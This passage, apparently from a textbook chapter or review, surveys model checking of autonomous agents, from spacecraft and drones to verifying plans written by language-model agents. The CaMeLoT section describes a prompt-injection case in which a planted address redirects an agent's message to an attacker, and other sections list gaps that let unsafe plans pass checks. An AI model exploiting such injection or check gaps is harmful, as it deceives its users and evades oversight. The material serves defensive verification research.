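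That is a good defence of proofs about processors, but it is weaker for agents, because a model of a rover or a drone also has to describe terrain, weather and people, which were not built to a specification.

Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, argues that Fetzer's point is valid only against someone who would abandon testing once a proof exists. The developers of seL4, an operating-system kernel with a full proof of its functions, still test it. They test code that is assumed to be correct in the proof, configurations the proof doesn't cover, how fast the kernel runs, and whether its interface is what they intended.

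Testing can't replace the proof either. A driver can predict from a short test drive how a car will handle a steep hill, but tests of a computer system don't allow such reliable predictions. Paulson compares a computer system to a car that drives beautifully but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it.

### Three gaps

"The model may be wrong" covers three different problems, and each needs a different remedy.

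- **Between the model and the agent.** The program does something that the model leaves out. For example, the file-clearing program might skip the backup when the tape drive takes too long to respond, while the plan has no such move.
- **Between the model and the environment.** The program matches the plan, but the world behaves differently from the way the model assumes. The faulty tape drive is one example, and a permanently locked file is another.
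- **Between the property and the intention.** The program and the world both match the model, and the property holds, but it isn't what the owner wanted.

A small change to the repaired file-clearing plan, with its limit of three attempts, creates the last of these problems. Suppose a designer adds a move from Report to Delete 1 so that the agent can free space faster. The agent can now run Scan, Backup, Delete 1, Report, Delete 1, Report, and so on, relying on a single backup for every deletion. A file saved after that backup has no copy, and the agent will delete it once it counts as old.

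The plan still satisfies "no Delete before the first Backup", because a backup came first. The search reaches the same seven joint states as before, and none is bad. The report requirement also holds, since every cycle still passes through Report. Even the stricter automaton that requires a fresh backup after each scan accepts the plan, because the agent skips the scan as well.

To catch the fault, the automaton has to go back to "waiting" whenever it reads Report. The checker then returns the counterexample Scan, Backup, Delete 1, Report, Delete 1.

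*Verification for space robotics*, by Cardoso, Farrell and colleagues, defines verification as showing that a system conforms to its requirements, and validation as showing that it meets its stakeholders' needs. A model checker does only verification, though the runs it produces can help the owner with validation.

### The Remote Agent on Deep Space 1

NASA's Deep Space 1 probe, launched in October 1998, carried an experimental controller called the Remote Agent. One component planned the spacecraft's tasks, another carried them out, and a third diagnosed faults. In *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, Havelund, Lowry and colleagues describe how researchers used Spin early in the software's development to examine the services that the plan-execution component used to run several processes at once.

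The prototype was written in LISP, which Spin can't read, so the researchers translated the code by hand into Spin's language and left out details to keep the model small. Spin found five concurrency errors, faults that appear only when processes interleave in particular ways. The developers acknowledged that testing would not have found these errors.

The Remote Agent took control of the spacecraft in May 1999 and deadlocked during the experiment. The cause was a concurrency error in a neighbouring part of the software that the Spin study had not covered. It had the same structure as one of the five errors Spin had already found. A second verification effort, begun after the deadlock, located the error quickly.

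The earlier study gave no protection outside the code it modelled, as the sceptics say. But the deadlock is poor evidence against model checking, because the method had already caught the same type of error where someone had applied it. The obstacle was the work of building models by hand. Havelund and colleagues therefore also report progress on automatic translation and abstraction, so that developers could eventually use such tools in their ordinary work. Java PathFinder, a model checker for Java programs, came out of this research.

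### Checking the agent's actual program

Java PathFinder runs a program on a modified Java virtual machine. Whenever the program could continue in more than one way, the checker tries each option. It doesn't need a separate model of the code because it explores the program's own executions.

Researchers at the University of Liverpool and elsewhere extended this tool to *belief-desire-intention* (BDI) agents. A BDI agent is a program that keeps explicit lists of its beliefs about the world, its goals, and its intentions, which are the goals it is actively pursuing. (These words are metaphors for data structures and don't imply a human mind.) In Gwendolen, a language for such agents, a programmer writes plans of the form

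trigger : guard ← body.

For example, a rescue robot may have the goal of being able to leave an area. One of its plans has that goal as the trigger and the belief that a human is in the current square as the guard. When the robot has both, the plan's body adds the belief that the robot has found someone. Other plans send the robot to a square it hasn't yet visited.

The interpreter that runs Gwendolen programs is itself written in Java, so Java PathFinder can run the interpreter and the agent together. The extended checker, AJPF (Agent Java PathFinder), can also read the agent's beliefs, goals, intentions and latest action. Its property language adds operators for these to LTL:

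- B f means that the agent believes f.
- G f means that it has the goal f.
- I f means that it intends f.
- A f means that its latest action was f.

AJPF turns the temporal part of a property into a Büchi automaton and searches for a violation, as Spin does.

This nearly closes the gap between the model and the agent, because the program that passes the check is the one that will make the decisions. The only remaining difference is the ordinary Java software and hardware that will run it in service. Checking is slower, though, because AJPF has to execute real code to produce each new state.

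The method also requires a decision-maker written in this style. The designers must separate high-level choices, such as where to fly, from the continuous control that keeps an aircraft level. A neural network that turns camera images directly into steering commands has no list of beliefs for AJPF to inspect.

### Verifying choices instead of outcomes

In 2013 Fisher, Dennis and Webster, in *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, set out a four-step method for such agents:

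1. Write or model the decision-making agent, and list the inputs it can receive and the outputs it can send.
2. Check it in an unrestricted environment, where any combination of inputs can arrive.
3. Where necessary, add theorems or assumptions about the physical parts and the surroundings, and deduce properties of the whole system.
4. If the agent changes, revise step 1. If knowledge of the environment improves, revise step 3.

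The second step assumes almost nothing about the environment and lets it send any input. If the list of inputs is complete, this includes everything the real environment can send, so a property that holds in the modeled environment also holds in the real one. As with the merged states used in abstraction, the checker may report failures that could never occur.

An agent can't ensure an invariance property such as □¬bad when its environment might do anything, so the property has to change as well. Fisher and colleagues instead verify □B(¬bad), which means that the agent always believes nothing bad is happening. They also verify that the agent never intends something it believes will lead to harm, so the guarantee covers its decisions but not their effects.

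They settle for this partly because no model of the real world is exact, so nobody can be certain what an action will do. They also argue that we judge people in much the same way, by asking whether they made the safest choice they could with the information they had. When regulators certify an aircraft, they usually assume that the pilot will try to keep it safe, whereas a model checker can examine whether a program will try to do so.

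Fisher and colleagues also want to distinguish a robot that causes harm knowingly from one that does so because its beliefs were wrong. The distinction helps an investigator decide what to repair. But a person hit by the robot is harmed either way, so an owner who cares about outcomes can't stop at step 2.

### Rescue robots and a cruise control

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, applied the method to a robot that searches a collapsed building for a survivor. The building is a grid of three squares by three, and the robot's sensors can report a human or no human at any moment. AJPF verified two properties of the robot's program:

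- If the robot believes it can leave, it believes either that it has found the human or that the area is empty.
- If it never believes that it sees a human, it will eventually believe that it has visited all nine squares.

Neither property implies that the robot will find anyone. To get that result, Dennis and colleagues also assumed that the robot believes it sees a human exactly when they are in the same square, that it believes it is in a square exactly when it is there, and that the human stays still. An automatic prover then deduced that the robot will eventually find the human.

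The proof fails without the last assumption, because a survivor who keeps moving might always be in a different square. Readers can see this limitation in the theorem, but they would have had to read the code to find it if the stationary human had been built into a simulation.

They handled a second robot, which lifts rubble, the same way. The searcher's program always sends a message after finding a human, and the lifter's program responds to any such message. If every message arrives and lifting rubble eventually clears the area, the lifter will come to believe that the human is free.

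In another example, the physical analysis came from Loos and colleagues, who had used a theorem prover for continuous motion to prove that cars will not collide if they accelerate only when the gap ahead meets a safety formula. The formula uses the cars' positions and speeds, their braking limits and the reaction time. Dennis and colleagues wrote a cruise-control agent with further goals, such as driving at the speed limit and overtaking on the correct side. They used AJPF to verify that the agent accelerates only when it believes the gap is safe, so these goals don't interfere with the rule.

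The two results can be combined only if the car calculates the gap correctly. A car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 30 metres during a one-second reaction time. If a programmer left that distance out of the formula, the agent would still pass AJPF's check, because its belief would match the result of the faulty calculation.

### Satellites in formation

The satellite study is a better test of the method, because the software was not written with verification in mind. Each satellite must take up a position in a formation in low Earth orbit. Each thruster has two fuel lines, so the agent can switch lines if one breaks. The developers had already tested the software in simulation and on physical models in a laboratory, and had deliberately introduced faults.

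A separate program turns continuous readings, such as fuel pressure, into simple beliefs, such as "thruster x is broken". Dennis and colleagues read the possible inputs from this program's code and had AJPF try them in different combinations. The table gives some of the results, all of which depend on stated assumptions, for example, that a request for a route eventually produces one.

| Situation | What AJPF verified | States | Time |
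|---|---|---|---|
| No thruster can break | The satellite eventually believes it is holding its position | 33 | 10 seconds |
| Thruster x can break, but switching lines repairs it | The same | 2,890 | 7 minutes |
| Any of the three thrusters can break | The satellite eventually believes either that it is holding its position or that a thruster is broken | 16,609 | 1 hour 19 minutes |
| A leader directs four satellites | Whenever the leader believes they form a square, it will eventually believe they form a line | 3,333 | 1 hour 5 minutes |

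The check exposed errors that simulation and testing had missed. In one, news of a broken thruster arrived after the satellite had abandoned its manoeuvre. In the other, a thruster broke again after a successful repair. The developers added plans for both. Fisher and colleagues report another bug in which a satellite that received new orders while correcting its path could try to move to two places at once.

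These environments were more restricted than the method recommends. Sensor readings could change only when the agent acted, and each check covered only a few of the possible positions. In the second row of the table, the researchers left out failures of the other two thrusters because the automaton for the necessary assumptions became too large to build in a reasonable time. State explosion therefore makes the model match the environment less closely, since the real satellite might receive any of the inputs removed to make a check feasible. Dennis and colleagues list the inputs for each check, so readers can at least see what is missing.

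### An unmanned aircraft and the Rules of the Air

Under UK guidance, unmanned aircraft should be as safe as piloted ones and behave equivalently. In *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*, Webster, Cameron and colleagues wrote a Gwendolen agent to direct a simulated aircraft from taxiing to landing, and formulated 23 properties for it. Eight express Rules of the Air, the official regulations for pilots. The other 15 came from interviews with experts and cover good practice that the rules don't spell out, such as checking the fuel before taxiing.

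Most of the properties held at the first attempt. One of those that failed required the agent to eventually delete each belief about its fuel level. AJPF reported the violation in less than six minutes. The agent asked for its fuel level at three points in a flight but deleted the old figure at only two of them, so it could hold two different figures at once. It might then have approved a route for which it had too little fuel. Flight simulation had not revealed the bug because the simulated aircraft always had plenty of fuel. After the researchers added the missing deletion, a full check took almost two hours and found no error.

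The bug is a good reason to check the actual program, since a designer drawing a model by hand would probably have included all three deletions.

The study also contains real examples of the gap between property and intention. One rule requires two aircraft approaching head-on to turn right. Another requires the commander to take all possible measures to avoid a collision, and a third forbids flying dangerously close to other aircraft. Webster and colleagues translate all three into the same formula:

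□(B intruder → ◇B emergency-avoid)

The formula requires that if the agent believes there is an intruder, it will eventually believe that it has entered its emergency-avoidance phase. It includes neither a right turn nor a distance. The researchers consider it adequate because they assume that the route planner will then steer right and around the intruder. But "eventually" sets no deadline, so an agent that began to turn after the two aircraft had met would also satisfy the formula.

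To check a rule that aircraft keep at least 500 feet apart, they added a simple physical model with positions, headings and speeds. AJPF checked head-on encounters in which the sensor first detects the intruder at distances from 16,700 to 20,000 feet, in steps of one metre. The aircraft stayed more than 500 feet apart in every case.

The researchers then compared this model with a detailed flight simulator. With the sensor at its full range, the minimum separation was 1,129 feet in the model and 820 feet in the simulator. In the model, the aircraft could change heading instantly, whereas the simulated aircraft turned at 0.83 degrees per second. Adding that turn rate to the model reduced its minimum separation to 929 feet, and the property still held when they checked it again.

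The model overestimated the separation both times, which is the dangerous direction for an error. This made no difference with the limit at 500 feet, but with a limit of 900 feet, AJPF would have verified a manoeuvre that failed in the simulator. The simulator is also a model, and nobody compared it with a real aircraft.

The more realistic model also covers fewer situations. In the simpler environment, a sensor reports either an intruder or no intruder. AJPF tries both, which covers every direction of approach as far as the agent's decision is concerned. The physical model covers only one intruder, flying straight towards the aircraft at the same constant altitude. Webster and colleagues therefore recommend using several models with different amounts of detail, because the coarse one tests the agent's decisions in more situations and the detailed one can test rules about distances.

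### Guaranteed safe AI

Some AI safety researchers want proofs about the effects of powerful AI systems as well as their choices. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose a framework with three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

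The words "relative to the world model" are a concession to Fetzer's point. The framework also requires a model of the environment, which Fisher and colleagues could leave unrestricted because they asked only about the agent's decisions. A developer who wants to prove that no harm will result from those decisions has to specify how the world will respond to them.

Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, doubts that anyone can model the threats that matter most accurately enough for a proof to give a strong guarantee. Dickson argues that proofs are about systems of symbols, and that the physical and biological processes behind those threats are too complex to model that accurately. Proving that a new drug is harmless, for instance, would require a model of the human body and accurate data about the people who take the drug.

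One reply is that a world model can allow a range of responses wide enough to include the real one, as the unrestricted environment does for a rescue robot's sensors, instead of predicting exactly what will happen. A proof that two aircraft stay 500 feet apart needs only limits on their speeds and turning rates. If the developers are unsure of those limits, a runtime monitor can compare the model's predictions with sensor readings and switch to a simpler controller when they differ.

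This reply is convincing for aircraft, power grids and other machines whose behaviour engineers can already bound. It is much less convincing when the harm depends on how people react, as it would for an AI system that gives advice or writes messages to strangers. If the model included every possible reaction, almost any message could lead to harm, and the verifier would approve almost none. A narrower model would let some messages through, but someone would need evidence about people to justify the reactions it left out. Better automated provers would make verification easier but would not supply this evidence.

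## Whether plans written by language models can be checked

A model checker searches a finite set of states, but a language model isn't supplied with one. Its next action can depend on everything in the conversation so far. With a vocabulary of 100,000 words and word fragments, there are 10⁵⁰ possible texts of just ten items, and an agent's conversation can run to many thousands. Nobody can search that many states, so checking requires a smaller model of the states from another source.

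Researchers have tried four sources for the model to be checked: the workflow graph a developer builds around the language model, a plan the language model writes as code, a formal model it writes from an English description, and statistics from recorded runs. These sources differ in what a successful check guarantees and what the owner still has to trust.

### The workflow graph

Developers often build agents with a framework, a software library that lets them lay out the work as a graph. A node may be a call to the language model, a tool, a router that selects the next branch, or a pause for human approval. The language model generates text at its own nodes and may select between branches, but it can follow only the edges in the graph. The graph is therefore already a transition system, much like the plan of the file-clearing agent.

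*Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that reads this graph directly from workflows built with four frameworks (LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and Google ADK). This avoids building the model by hand, which was the obstacle in the Remote Agent study. For comparison, describing one eight-node email workflow in Spin's language takes about 60 lines.

Agentproof first looks for faults in the graph itself. In the email workflow, a developer has added a step that drafts replies to normal-priority messages but forgotten to connect it to the step that sends the replies. Agentproof reports the path from the start to the drafting step. A runtime monitor would not detect this fault until a normal-priority message arrived. Agentproof also checks for unreachable exits and loops with no way out.

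Agentproof then checks rules about the order of events. It turns each rule into a small deterministic automaton, forms its product with the graph, and searches for a reachable bad state, as the model checker did for early deletions. The product of a 12-node graph and a two-state automaton has at most 24 states. In one workflow, this search found that a review was missing after an email was drafted, which ten random runs had not exposed.

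Xavier and colleagues tested the program on 18 workflows that they wrote themselves, with known mistakes included. It found structural defects in five and reported a missing human approval step in ten. Because the mistakes were planted, these results show what the program can detect, not how often real workflows go wrong. The paper's precision figure implies that only three of the ten missing approvals were clear violations, while six were arguable and one was a false alarm. The structural checks are fast enough, taking about 0.1 seconds on an artificial graph with 5,000 nodes, and none of the 18 workflows had more than 12.

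If the search finds no bad state, no path through the graph breaks the rule. But two of Agentproof's rules are weaker than they look:

- The standard human-approval check passes if the graph has an approval step anywhere, even on a branch that never leads to the dangerous tool. A stricter optional check removes every approval step and tests whether the tool is still reachable. If it is, some path avoids approval.
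- The rule "draft_email -> F human_review" resembles a response property, but its automaton reports a violation only if a second draft comes before a review. A workflow that drafts one email, sends it without review and stops will pass.

The owner also has to trust the part of the program that extracts the graph. For LangGraph, this part recognises an approval step by the word "human" in the step's name. An approval step called "manager_signoff" would count as a call to the language model and could raise a false alarm. A language-model step called "humanize_reply" could count as an approval, which is a worse error. Xavier and colleagues validated the extraction on only 27 small test cases.

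Even a perfect graph leaves out what happens inside each step. It may show that every deletion follows an approval, but not which file the agent deletes. Many agents also have no such graph to check. Dantas and colleagues note in their review that most deployed agents plan as they go, in response to what they observe.

### A plan written as code

Some agents write a whole plan as a program before they act. A program has definite steps, branches and loops, so software can convert it into an automaton. In *Joint Verification and Refinement of Language Models for Safety-Constrained Planning* (2024), Yang, Ward and colleagues used a language model to write robot programs, an algorithm to convert each program into an automaton, and a model checker to test the automaton. They then trained the language model further on plans that had passed, and report a 30 percent improvement in its probability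 of writing a compliant plan.

They also state a theorem that would allow verified plans to be joined without another check, as long as the two steps at the join don't break the rule. This works for invariance properties, but the theorem's conditions aren't enough for every safety property. Suppose the rule is to delete at most one file. One plan deletes a file and then waits, and another waits and then deletes a file. Each plan obeys the rule, and both steps at the join are waits, but the joined plan deletes two files.

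*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to agents that read untrusted text. In *prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in a message or web page, and the language model may follow them. *CaMeLoT* extends CaMeL, a Google DeepMind defence that divides the work between two language models. The *privileged* model receives the user's request and writes the plan in a restricted form of Python. The *quarantined* model extracts information from untrusted text but can't use tools. CaMeL records where each value came from and checks every tool call as it happens. CaMeLoT adds a check of the whole plan before any tool runs.

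### Checking a three-line plan

The paper works through a plan for sending Bob a message. In words, its three lines are:

1. Read the messages in a channel and store them as *messages*.
2. Ask the quarantined model to find Bob's email address in *messages*, and store it as *email*.
3. Send "Meeting at 3pm" to *email*.

The steps are reasonable, but an attacker could post a false address in the channel. The quarantined model might extract that address, and the agent would then write to the attacker. The owner therefore sets this policy:

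AG(call_send_direct_message → recipient_trusted)

In CTL, AG means "in every state on every path". The policy requires that whenever the agent sends a direct message, the recipient comes from a trusted source.

CaMeLoT gives each value one of four labels. From most to least trustworthy, the labels cover values written into the plan, values from the user's query, output from external tools, and output from the quarantined model. A value computed from several others gets the least trustworthy of their labels. The channel's messages therefore count as untrusted, as does the address that the quarantined model finds in them.

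The plan becomes a chain of five states: a start, one state for each line, and an end. After the first line, the model marks *email* as *tainted*, and the next transition passes that mark on to the recipient. In the state for the third line, the agent sends a message to a tainted recipient, which violates the policy. The model checker nuXmv returns the path to this state as a counterexample. CaMeLoT puts the counterexample into English and asks the privileged model for a better plan, all before the agent has read the channel.

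If the user's request included Bob's address, the privileged model could write it into the plan, and the new plan would pass. A plan with an address that the model had made up would also pass, because every value written into the plan counts as trusted. Made-up information was a common violation in the verifier-tax study, so this gap could matter in practice.

CaMeLoT has to approximate branches and loops. It ignores their conditions, so in its model the agent can take either branch and can always repeat a loop or leave it. As with the merged Delete state, a prohibition that holds in the model also holds for the plan if the labels are right, but a harmless plan may fail. For example, a loop over ten files can repeat forever in the model, so without a fairness assumption the plan fails a requirement that it eventually finish.

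For another type of CTL requirement, the approximation can hide a fault in the plan. Suppose a user wants the agent to look through recent transactions and change a password if any are suspicious. CaMeLoT checks that changing the password is still *possible* after the agent has looked through the transactions. CaMeLoT ignores the conditions on branches, so the check passes even if the plan changes the password only under a condition that can never be true.

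### How CaMeLoT performed

Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL and CaMeLoT on the same 97 tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle messages, bank accounts, travel bookings and office work. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the plans.

| Result | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Both allowed the plan, and it worked | 42 |
| Both allowed the plan, but it didn't do the task | 22 |
| Both blocked the plan | 17 |
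| The plan passed only under CaMeLoT | 9 |
| The plan passed only under CaMeL | 7 |

Excluding the 22 plans that didn't do the task, CaMeLoT and CaMeL agreed in 59 of 75 cases. CaMeLoT could fully reproduce 22 of CaMeL's 28 security policies for tools that change something. Most of the other six depend on facts known only when the plan runs, such as who can read a shared file, so CaMeL still checks each call during execution.

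This test included no attacks, so it doesn't measure resistance to prompt injection, and every blocked plan was an attempt at a legitimate request. If each plan had to pass both systems, the agent would have completed 42 tasks, compared with 49 under CaMeL alone. That difference probably overstates how many tasks the extra check would prevent, because the researchers had switched off plan repair except for unsupported code.

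Another experiment used rules that CaMeL can't express. The agent responds to security alerts, and the rules include confirming which computer is affected before isolating it and resolving or escalating every ticket the agent creates. Nikolaou and colleagues wrote one safe plan and seven unsafe variants. CaMeLoT caught all seven, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. In one variant, the agent never isolates the infected computer, which may be what an attacker wants. A rule that isolation must eventually happen catches this, just as □◇Report caught the idle file-clearing agent. CaMeLoT also caught all four unsafe plans that Haiku 4.5 wrote, including one produced after a hurried user asked it to skip approval.

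These rules are fixed in advance, but CaMeLoT can also derive requirements from the user's request. The language model chooses from a list of templates, such as "b is allowed only after a", and ordinary code turns its choice into CTL. This identified exactly the right set of required state-changing actions on 85 of the 97 AgentDojo tasks. On the other 12, a plan could pass without doing everything the user asked, or fail for leaving out something the user didn't ask for.

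The researchers also had models write CTL directly. They counted a formula as usable if it had valid syntax and referred to tools and facts that exist. GPT-4.1 nano's formulas were all usable for only 12 of the 97 tasks, while Haiku 4.5's were all usable for 96. Templates may therefore matter less for better models, although a usable formula may still not express what the user meant.

CaMeLoT's main advantage over checking a separate description of a plan is that the agent runs the same code that passed the check. The owner still has to trust the labels, the conversion into a state machine, and the tools themselves, which CaMeLoT treats as black boxes.

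### Translating a plan from English

When a plan exists only in English, a language model can write the formal version. *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a simplified version of PlanBench, a benchmark of planning problems. Each case describes a situation, some actions, a goal and a plan, and the task is to decide whether the plan is valid.

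In the formal method, the language model writes an input file for the model checker NuSMV. The file has a yes-or-no variable for each fact, initial values, and a rule for how each action changes the facts. Another variable steps through the plan in order. The language model also writes the property ◇goal, which means that the goal is eventually reached, and NuSMV checks it. In the direct method, the language model judges the plan itself. All figures are percentages, and accuracy leaves out the undecided cases.

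| Model and method | Undecided | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, formal | 34.6 | 52.1 |
| GPT-4o, direct | 0 | 80.4 |
| GPT-5, formal | 6.9 | 95.9 |
| GPT-5, direct | 0 | 99.6 |

With GPT-5, the formal method gave the right answer about 89% of the time, counting undecided cases as failures. It was less accurate than direct judgement because GPT-5 had to get dozens of details right in a formal model instead of giving a one-word answer. A syntax error leaves the case undecided, and a wrong detail can reverse the verdict.

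Most of GPT-5's wrong verdicts were rejections of valid plans. When the formal method accepted a plan, it was right 99.4% of the time, but it accepted only 93.3% of the valid plans on which it reached a verdict. We would expect this when the check is whether a plan reaches a goal. If the language model leaves out an initial fact, some later action can't happen and the plan doesn't reach the goal. A mistake is much less likely to make a bad plan reach it.

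Mistakes are likely to have the opposite effect when the rule is a prohibition. A model in which too little can happen will satisfy □¬bad, just as an idle agent does. The high precision in this experiment is therefore no evidence that the method would be reliable for safety rules, which the study didn't test.

The formal method still has the advantage of producing a model that people can inspect. They can read it, rerun the check, or test it against other requirements. A direct judgement from a language model provides only a verdict. But the formal model is useful only if someone inspects it. Ramani and colleagues report that some of GPT-5's models passed verification without fully reflecting the plan, so even a correct verdict can come from a faulty model. The check also isn't independent, because the same language model interprets the plan and writes both the formal model and the property.

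If the problem already exists in PDDL, a validator such as VAL is a better choice than model checking for a fixed list of actions, because no language model has to rewrite anything. Model checking becomes more useful when a plan has branches or its author wants to test several requirements. VeriPlan combines language models with model checking for ordinary users. According to Dantas and colleagues, a study of the tool with 12 participants found that model checking improved the quality of their plans and their satisfaction.

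### How accurate translations are

The most widely cited figures come from *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024), which tested how well models translate English descriptions into PDDL problem files. Of GPT-4o's files, 96.1% had valid syntax and 94.4% were solvable by a planner, but only 24.8% described the right problem. The best model in the study, a version of Gemma 2 27B with extra training on the task, reached 34.2%.

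Comparing text isn't enough to find the correct files, because two files can describe the same problem in different ways. Zuo and colleagues turn each file into a graph of its objects and facts, add any facts that the goal implies, and look for a one-to-one matching between the two graphs. The scores are low partly because this test is strict. The models often declared types for their objects in domains that don't use types, and accuracy rose considerably when the researchers ignored this error.

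In more recent tests, results vary widely with what the model has to write. Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, ran GPT-4.1 mini on 60 Planetarium problems and let it revise its answers using error messages. It got 27% right, or 42% with an example in the prompt. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, set an easier task. The models were given the actions and objects in PDDL and had to write only the goal, or report that it couldn't be expressed. Six models from 2025 were right 92% to 96% of the time.

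*End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (Bayat, Ozay and colleagues, 2026) tests how well language models translate English into linear temporal logic (LTL). The test uses 1,475 LTL formulas, most of them generated at random, each described in English in several ways. With examples in the prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 produced a formula equivalent to the original 69% of the time, and GPT-5.5 67%.

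| Test | What the model had to write | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Zuo and colleagues | a PDDL initial state and goal | 25% to 34% for the best models |
| Rosa and colleagues | the same | 27% to 42% |
| Balyo and colleagues | a PDDL goal only | 92% to 96% |
| Bayat and colleagues | an LTL formula | 67% to 69% for the two best models |

The LTL result probably understates how well these models would handle typical safety rules. The formulas had up to 80 symbols and nine levels of nested temporal operators, and accuracy fell as formulas became more complex. A typical rule such as "Delete nothing before the first backup" is far simpler. Errors also sometimes came from the English descriptions, which language models had paraphrased from the originals. After checking the paraphrases that every tested model got wrong, the researchers rewrote 29% of all the paraphrases, which raised the average score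 by about ten percentage points.

Models did better on ordinary engineering requirements in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026). GPT 5.2 scored between 0.83 and 0.93, and Claude Opus 4.5 between 0.75 and 0.87, depending on how many attempts counted. But for one requirement, the models often wrote the implication backwards. Such a mistake would turn "if the agent deletes a file, it has a backup" into "if the agent has a backup, it deletes the file", which allows the agent to delete files that have no backup.

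Automatic tests don't reliably expose these errors. In the experiments by Rosa and colleagues, a translation had to have valid syntax, fit the domain, produce a valid plan and pass a second language model's comparison with the English. For one in five Planetarium problems, the translation passed all these tests but didn't match the correct answer, even with an example in the prompt. The researchers checked 24 of the second model's judgements by hand and agreed with only 13. They report the same general pattern for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which often produced acceptable files but matched the correct answer less consistently.

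A better safeguard is to show the user what the formula means. The system of Bayat and colleagues translates each formula back into English and waits for the user to confirm it. The translation uses fixed rules rather than a language model, so an implication that is reversed in the formula will also be reversed in the English. The user still has to notice the error, and a requirement that doesn't match what the user intended can look fine when it is translated faithfully.

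### A model learned from recorded runs

A finite model can also be built from an agent's past behaviour. A *discrete-time Markov chain* is a transition system in which the probability of each move depends only on the current state. A program builds one by grouping the situations in recorded runs into a manageable number of states, then counting how often the agent moved from each state to each of the others.

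*Probabilistic model checking* calculates how likely such a chain is to violate a requirement. Let x(s) be the probability of ever reaching a bad state from state s. It is 1 if s is bad and 0 if no bad state is reachable from s. For every other state,

x(s) = Σ P(s, t) · x(t),

where P(s, t) is the probability of moving from s to t, and the sum covers every possible next state t.

Suppose that in recordings of a file-clearing agent, before its first backup, it goes from Scan to Backup 90% of the time, scans again 8% of the time, and goes straight to Delete 2% of the time. Deleting before the first backup breaks a rule, which the agent can no longer break once it has made a backup. The probability x of breaking the rule, starting from Scan, satisfies x = 0.08x + 0.02, so x = 0.02/0.92, or about 2.2%. The agent therefore meets a requirement that at most 5% of runs break the rule. LTL can't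 express this requirement because it concerns a proportion of runs.

ProbGuard, a monitor from 2025, uses this calculation while an agent is running. It works out which state of the learned chain the agent is in and warns if the probability of a violation is too high. An ordinary monitor that blocks forbidden actions gives no advance warning. According to Dantas and colleagues, ProbGuard warned of violations in simulated driving up to 15.84 seconds in advance without false alarms. For household agents, it reduced unsafe behaviour by 65% while the agents still completed 80% of their tasks.

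ProbGuard's guarantee is statistical, of a type known as *probably approximately correct*, which means that with enough data, an estimate is very likely to be close to the true value. Under a standard bound (Hoeffding's inequality), estimating a single probability to within one percentage point with 95% confidence requires about 18,400 independent observations. Rare events are a particular problem. If an agent never went from Scan to Delete in 1,000 visits to Scan, the true probability could still be as high as 0.3%. But a chain built from those counts alone would have no such move, so a model checker would report that an early deletion was impossible.

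The owner also has to trust that the future will resemble the recordings. A language model's next action can depend on something it read 50 steps earlier, which a simple state may not include. If the developer replaces the language model, or an attacker sends it messages unlike any in the recordings, the old probabilities may no longer apply. A learned chain is therefore a reasonable basis for early warnings, but not for a claim that something will never happen.

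### The state of the evidence

Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies from 2022 to 2026. Fifteen are mainly about verification, ten about enforcement and eight about writing specifications, with one study counted under both enforcement and specification. The other six are surveys or descriptions of how agents work. Only four of the verification studies use model checking, and ProbGuard is the only one of the 38 studies that uses a probabilistic model.

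Dantas and colleagues also rated how certain the main findings are, using an adapted version of GRADE, a scale from medical research. Each claim started at "high" and could lose one level for each of four weaknesses: limitations in the studies, conflicting results, tests that differ from real use, and too little data. Seven of the nine claims fell to "very low", losing a level for every weakness except conflicting results. Most rest on a single study in one or two narrow settings, often with no confidence intervals. The seven include Agentproof's speed, ProbGuard's early warnings, the PDDL translation figures, and the perfect compliance that AgentSpec and Agent-C achieved in some tests.

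The two claims rated "moderate" have broader support. One is that none of 16 agents scored above 60% on a safety benchmark with 2,000 test cases. The other is that language models write LTL with valid syntax more than 90% of the time, though the formulas may still be wrong.

A "very low" rating means that further studies will probably produce substantially different figures, as has already happened with translation. The rating doesn't affect the theorems. A search of a workflow graph's product covers every path in the graph, however few workflows anyone has tried it on. The remaining uncertainty is about how often the graph matches the real agent and how many useful plans the check rejects.

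The review has weaknesses. One person selected the studies, and when three of its authors repeated the search in September 2026, it returned only 13 of the original 38, along with ten suitable papers that the first search had missed. The review also notes a gap that affects every method based on exhaustive search. Existing verified systems handle plans of 5 to 30 actions, and none of the studies used model checking on realistic tasks that can take hundreds of actions.
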